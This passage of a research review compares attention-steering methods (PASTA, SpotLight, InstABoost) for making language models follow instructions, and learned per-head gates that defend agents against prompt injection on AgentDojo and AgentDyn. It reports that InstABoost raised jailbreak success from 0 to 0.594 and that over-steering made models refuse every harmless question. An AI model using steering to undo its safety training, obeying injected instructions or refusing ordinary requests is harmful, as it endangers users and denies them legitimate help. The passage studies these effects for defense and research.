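Both models are old, and neither had been trained to follow instructions. The researchers also took the heads selected on LLaMA-7B and tested them in Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA that had been trained to follow instructions. Using the heads shared by all four tasks barely changed Vicuna's format accuracy (65.4% to 66.1%), while using the heads selected for JSON alone raised it to 90.5%. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning preserves many heads' roles, but it gives little support to the idea that one group of heads handles all instructions.

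Selecting heads also takes time. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) reports that PASTA's original search takes about two hours, while two other ways of choosing heads take one or two minutes.

### SpotLight: a minimum in every head

Venkateswaran and Contractor compared SpotLight with PASTA on seven instruction-tuned models, selecting 75 heads in each model for PASTA. The figures are the share of IFEval prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint under loose scoring.

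| Model | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

SpotLight improved every model by 5 to 11 points. This is the most direct evidence that raising attention to ordinary constraints makes models follow them more often.

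The starting scores are surprisingly low, though. Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 55% of constraints without steering and 62% with it, whereas Li and colleagues measured 75% for the older Llama-3-8B. To mark the constraints, Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite each prompt as a task followed by a list. If the rewriting or something else in their setup lowered compliance, SpotLight's improvement may partly be a recovery of that loss.

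They also left testing emphasis on unimportant text to future work. Xiang's prompt-fading experiment shows why this control matters, because boosting text after the prompt also slowed the fading.

SpotLight also helped in longer conversations. When the instructions appeared only at the start, accuracy fell over five turns by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. This supports the idea that declining attention contributes to drift, a link that Li, Liu and colleagues could not establish by recording attention.

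Too much steering makes a model apply an instruction where it doesn't belong. In one test, the system prompt told models to refuse questions on certain topics. Under PASTA, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused every harmless question as well. SpotLight mostly avoided this at a target of 0.1. Higher targets increased both correct refusals and refusals of harmless questions.

### InstABoost: the same boost in every head

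Guardieiro and colleagues compared the three methods in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, with instructions such as answering in a sad tone rather than IFEval's checkable constraints. The table shows average success for each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
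| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |

Raising attention to the instruction helped most with tone and persona, and not at all with question answering or toxicity. In the last row, success means the model answered harmful requests, so a larger boost in attention to the wrong instruction can also undo safety training.

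Fluency held up well under both SpotLight and InstABoost, but SpotLight's replies became less relevant as its target rose. Asked to define art in a sad tone, the model with a target of 0.4 described its sadness and never mentioned art. At that target, every head gives the instruction at least 0.29 of its attention, including heads that would otherwise attend to the question. With InstABoost at a multiplier of 19, the model still answered the question. That multiplier raises a head's attention to the instruction from 0.001 to only 0.019, which leaves nearly all of its attention for other text.

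Guardieiro and colleagues describe this trade-off with a simplified model in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the prompt. If $n$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply at one step, the boost makes the instruction harder to override by a factor of about:

$$\frac{n e^B + k}{n + k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and a multiplier of 5, the weight of each competing rule falls by a factor of 1.4. This is useful if the competing text contradicts the instruction, but harmful if that text contains the question.

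Raising attention equally across heads could also backfire when the instruction bans a word, because it would strengthen any heads that copy the word from the instruction along with those that suppress it.

### Does it help to choose heads?

Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that raising attention in selected heads worked better than raising it in all heads, but Venkateswaran and Contractor found that raising it in all heads worked better than PASTA, which uses selected heads. These results conflict less than they seem to, because PASTA changes attention much more than SpotLight does. In the middle head of the earlier example, PASTA raises the instruction's attention mass to 0.84, while SpotLight raises it only to 0.095. A change as large as PASTA's probably has to leave most heads unchanged, or the model can no longer use the rest of the prompt.

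SpotLight's ablation tested steering smaller groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Granite-3.1-8B on IFEval. Steering one head, or all the heads in one layer, gave very uneven results that were often worse than no steering. Steering one head per layer, at the same index in each, beat no steering, and steering all heads worked best. Venkateswaran and Contractor conclude that information about instructions is spread across the model.

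Head numbers are arbitrary, so choosing the same number in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B gives an arbitrary set of 32 heads. Such a set still helps, which suggests that reaching many layers matters more than finding particular heads. But the ablation didn't include a well-chosen set spread over many layers. The missing comparison would apply the same mild rule to 75 selected heads, 75 random heads from the same layers, and all heads.

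On present evidence, a mild increase in attention works without choosing specific heads, but the choice matters for a large increase. Boosting every head can still act mainly through the few that already attend to the instruction. With a multiplier of 5, for example, InstABoost adds 0.004 to the attention mass on the instruction in a head that starts at 0.001, but 0.38 in a head that starts at 0.30. The success of boosting every head therefore doesn't show whether the group of instruction-reading heads is small or large.

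### A learned gate for each head

*Heads of Security* is a better test of whether heads need different treatment, because its method learns how much to change each one. The method sorts tokens into trusted text, untrusted text such as tool results, and chat-format markers. Each head gets a small table of gates between 0 and 1, which multiply its attention weights on each kind of token before the weights are rescaled.

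Suppose the "other text" in the earlier example is untrusted emails, and a head's gates are 1 for trusted text, 0.9 for markers and 0.1 for untrusted text. The weights on the first token, the instruction and the emails change from 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 to 0.864, 0.080 and 0.056. The instruction gains little because most of the freed weight goes to the first token, which is a marker. But the emails, which had seven times as much attention as the instruction, now have less than it does.

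The researchers trained only the gates, of which GPT-OSS-20B has 18,432, using pairs of replies in which the better one follows the user and the worse one follows an injected instruction. They also trained gates for Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than most models in this research. With the Llama gates, the success rate of injections fell from 23.1% to 0.9% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 18.5% to 1.4% on AgentDyn, another agent benchmark. But on AgentDyn, the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack also fell, from 33.7% to 18.3%.

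In both models, most heads attended less to untrusted text, while a minority attended more to it. The largest changes in Llama were in roughly layers 15 to 40 and the last ten of its 80 layers. In GPT-OSS, they were spread more evenly.

A control experiment replaced the learned gates in GPT-OSS-20B with the same fixed reduction for untrusted text in every head. The first column below gives the weight of untrusted text relative to trusted text, before rescaling, as a share of its normal value. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks completed under attack, and "attacks" is the share of injections that succeeded.

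| Weight of untrusted text | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% in every head | 60.8 | 11.1 | 50.5 | 24.3 |
| 9% in every head | 50.8 | 1.5 | 31.6 | 5.0 |
| 4% in every head | 22.6 | under 0.4 | 2.7 | under 0.4 |
| Learned for each head | 59.6 | 1.1 | 50.2 | 8.9 |

Uniform suppression can block nearly all the attacks, but only by making the agent much worse at its tasks. The learned gates block most attacks while the agent still completes about as many tasks as under the mildest uniform reduction. This is good evidence that treating heads differently helps when a model has to read a text without obeying it. Part of the advantage may come from the learned gates also depending on which kind of token is attending, which the uniform version ignores. Comparing them with a single learned table shared by all heads would isolate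 the effect of treating heads differently.

The researchers then switched off the gates in one group of heads at a time. The model had to summarize emails and report any injected instructions.

| Active gates | Obeyed the injection | Reported the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Heads that turn away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Heads that turn towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
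| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The model reported injections about two and a half times as often as the original when only the second group was active, which supports the idea that these heads help detect injections. It reported fewer than the original when all gates were active, so the full method makes a model ignore injections without mentioning them.

Both groups also reduced obedience by about the same amount, although one attends less to the untrusted text and the other attends more. The rates are too low to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that more attention to a text doesn't always make a model more likely to obey it. The effect depends on what the head does with the text it attends to.

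### Evidence against a simple link

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied prompts that surround a request the model would normally refuse with text meant to make it comply. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this text drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Other measures of attention, such as how much went to the first token, didn't distinguish the two outcomes either. The comparisons seem to be by layer, so differences between individual heads could have averaged out.

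In the next experiment, three models each answered one fixed prompt 100 times, with random sampling varying the outcome. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a linear classifier could often predict from the residual stream and the feed-forward layers whether the model would comply. The signal was much weaker in Mistral-7B, possibly because most of its replies had the same outcome.

Gautam and colleagues also changed selected heads directly. Mild changes, such as adding a constant to the heads' attention scores or multiplying their outputs by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, had weak and inconsistent effects, even in heads that an ablation had identified as important. Setting the top heads' outputs to zero made the model comply much less often on held-out prompts, but its replies to harmless requests stayed close to normal.

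These results can be consistent with those of SpotLight and InstABoost, despite the apparent conflict, because steering moves attention far beyond its normal range. If a head's attention mass on an instruction varies between 0.04 and 0.06 from run to run, that variation may not predict whether the model follows the instruction, but raising the mass to 0.21 could still affect whether it does.

The number of heads matters as well, because small changes in a thousand heads can add up to a large one. Gautam and colleagues made mild changes to a few heads, and in SpotLight's ablation, steering one head or one layer was unreliable.

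Removing heads can also change the reply when halving their output doesn't, because the reply depends on which outcome has the higher logit. Suppose complying leads refusing by 3 logits, and the selected heads contribute 4 logits towards complying. Halving their output reduces the lead to 1, so complying is still more likely. Removing them puts refusing ahead by 1. Removal also takes away everything the heads read from other tokens, including later tokens that already carry information from the instruction, while steering changes only how strongly the heads attend to the marked text.

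Finally, increasing attention to an instruction can fix a failure that low attention did not cause. In Rana's forbidden-word failures, for example, boosting the instruction might strengthen attention's existing push against the word enough to outweigh the feed-forward contribution. A detector based on low attention would have missed those failures, even if steering could have prevented them.
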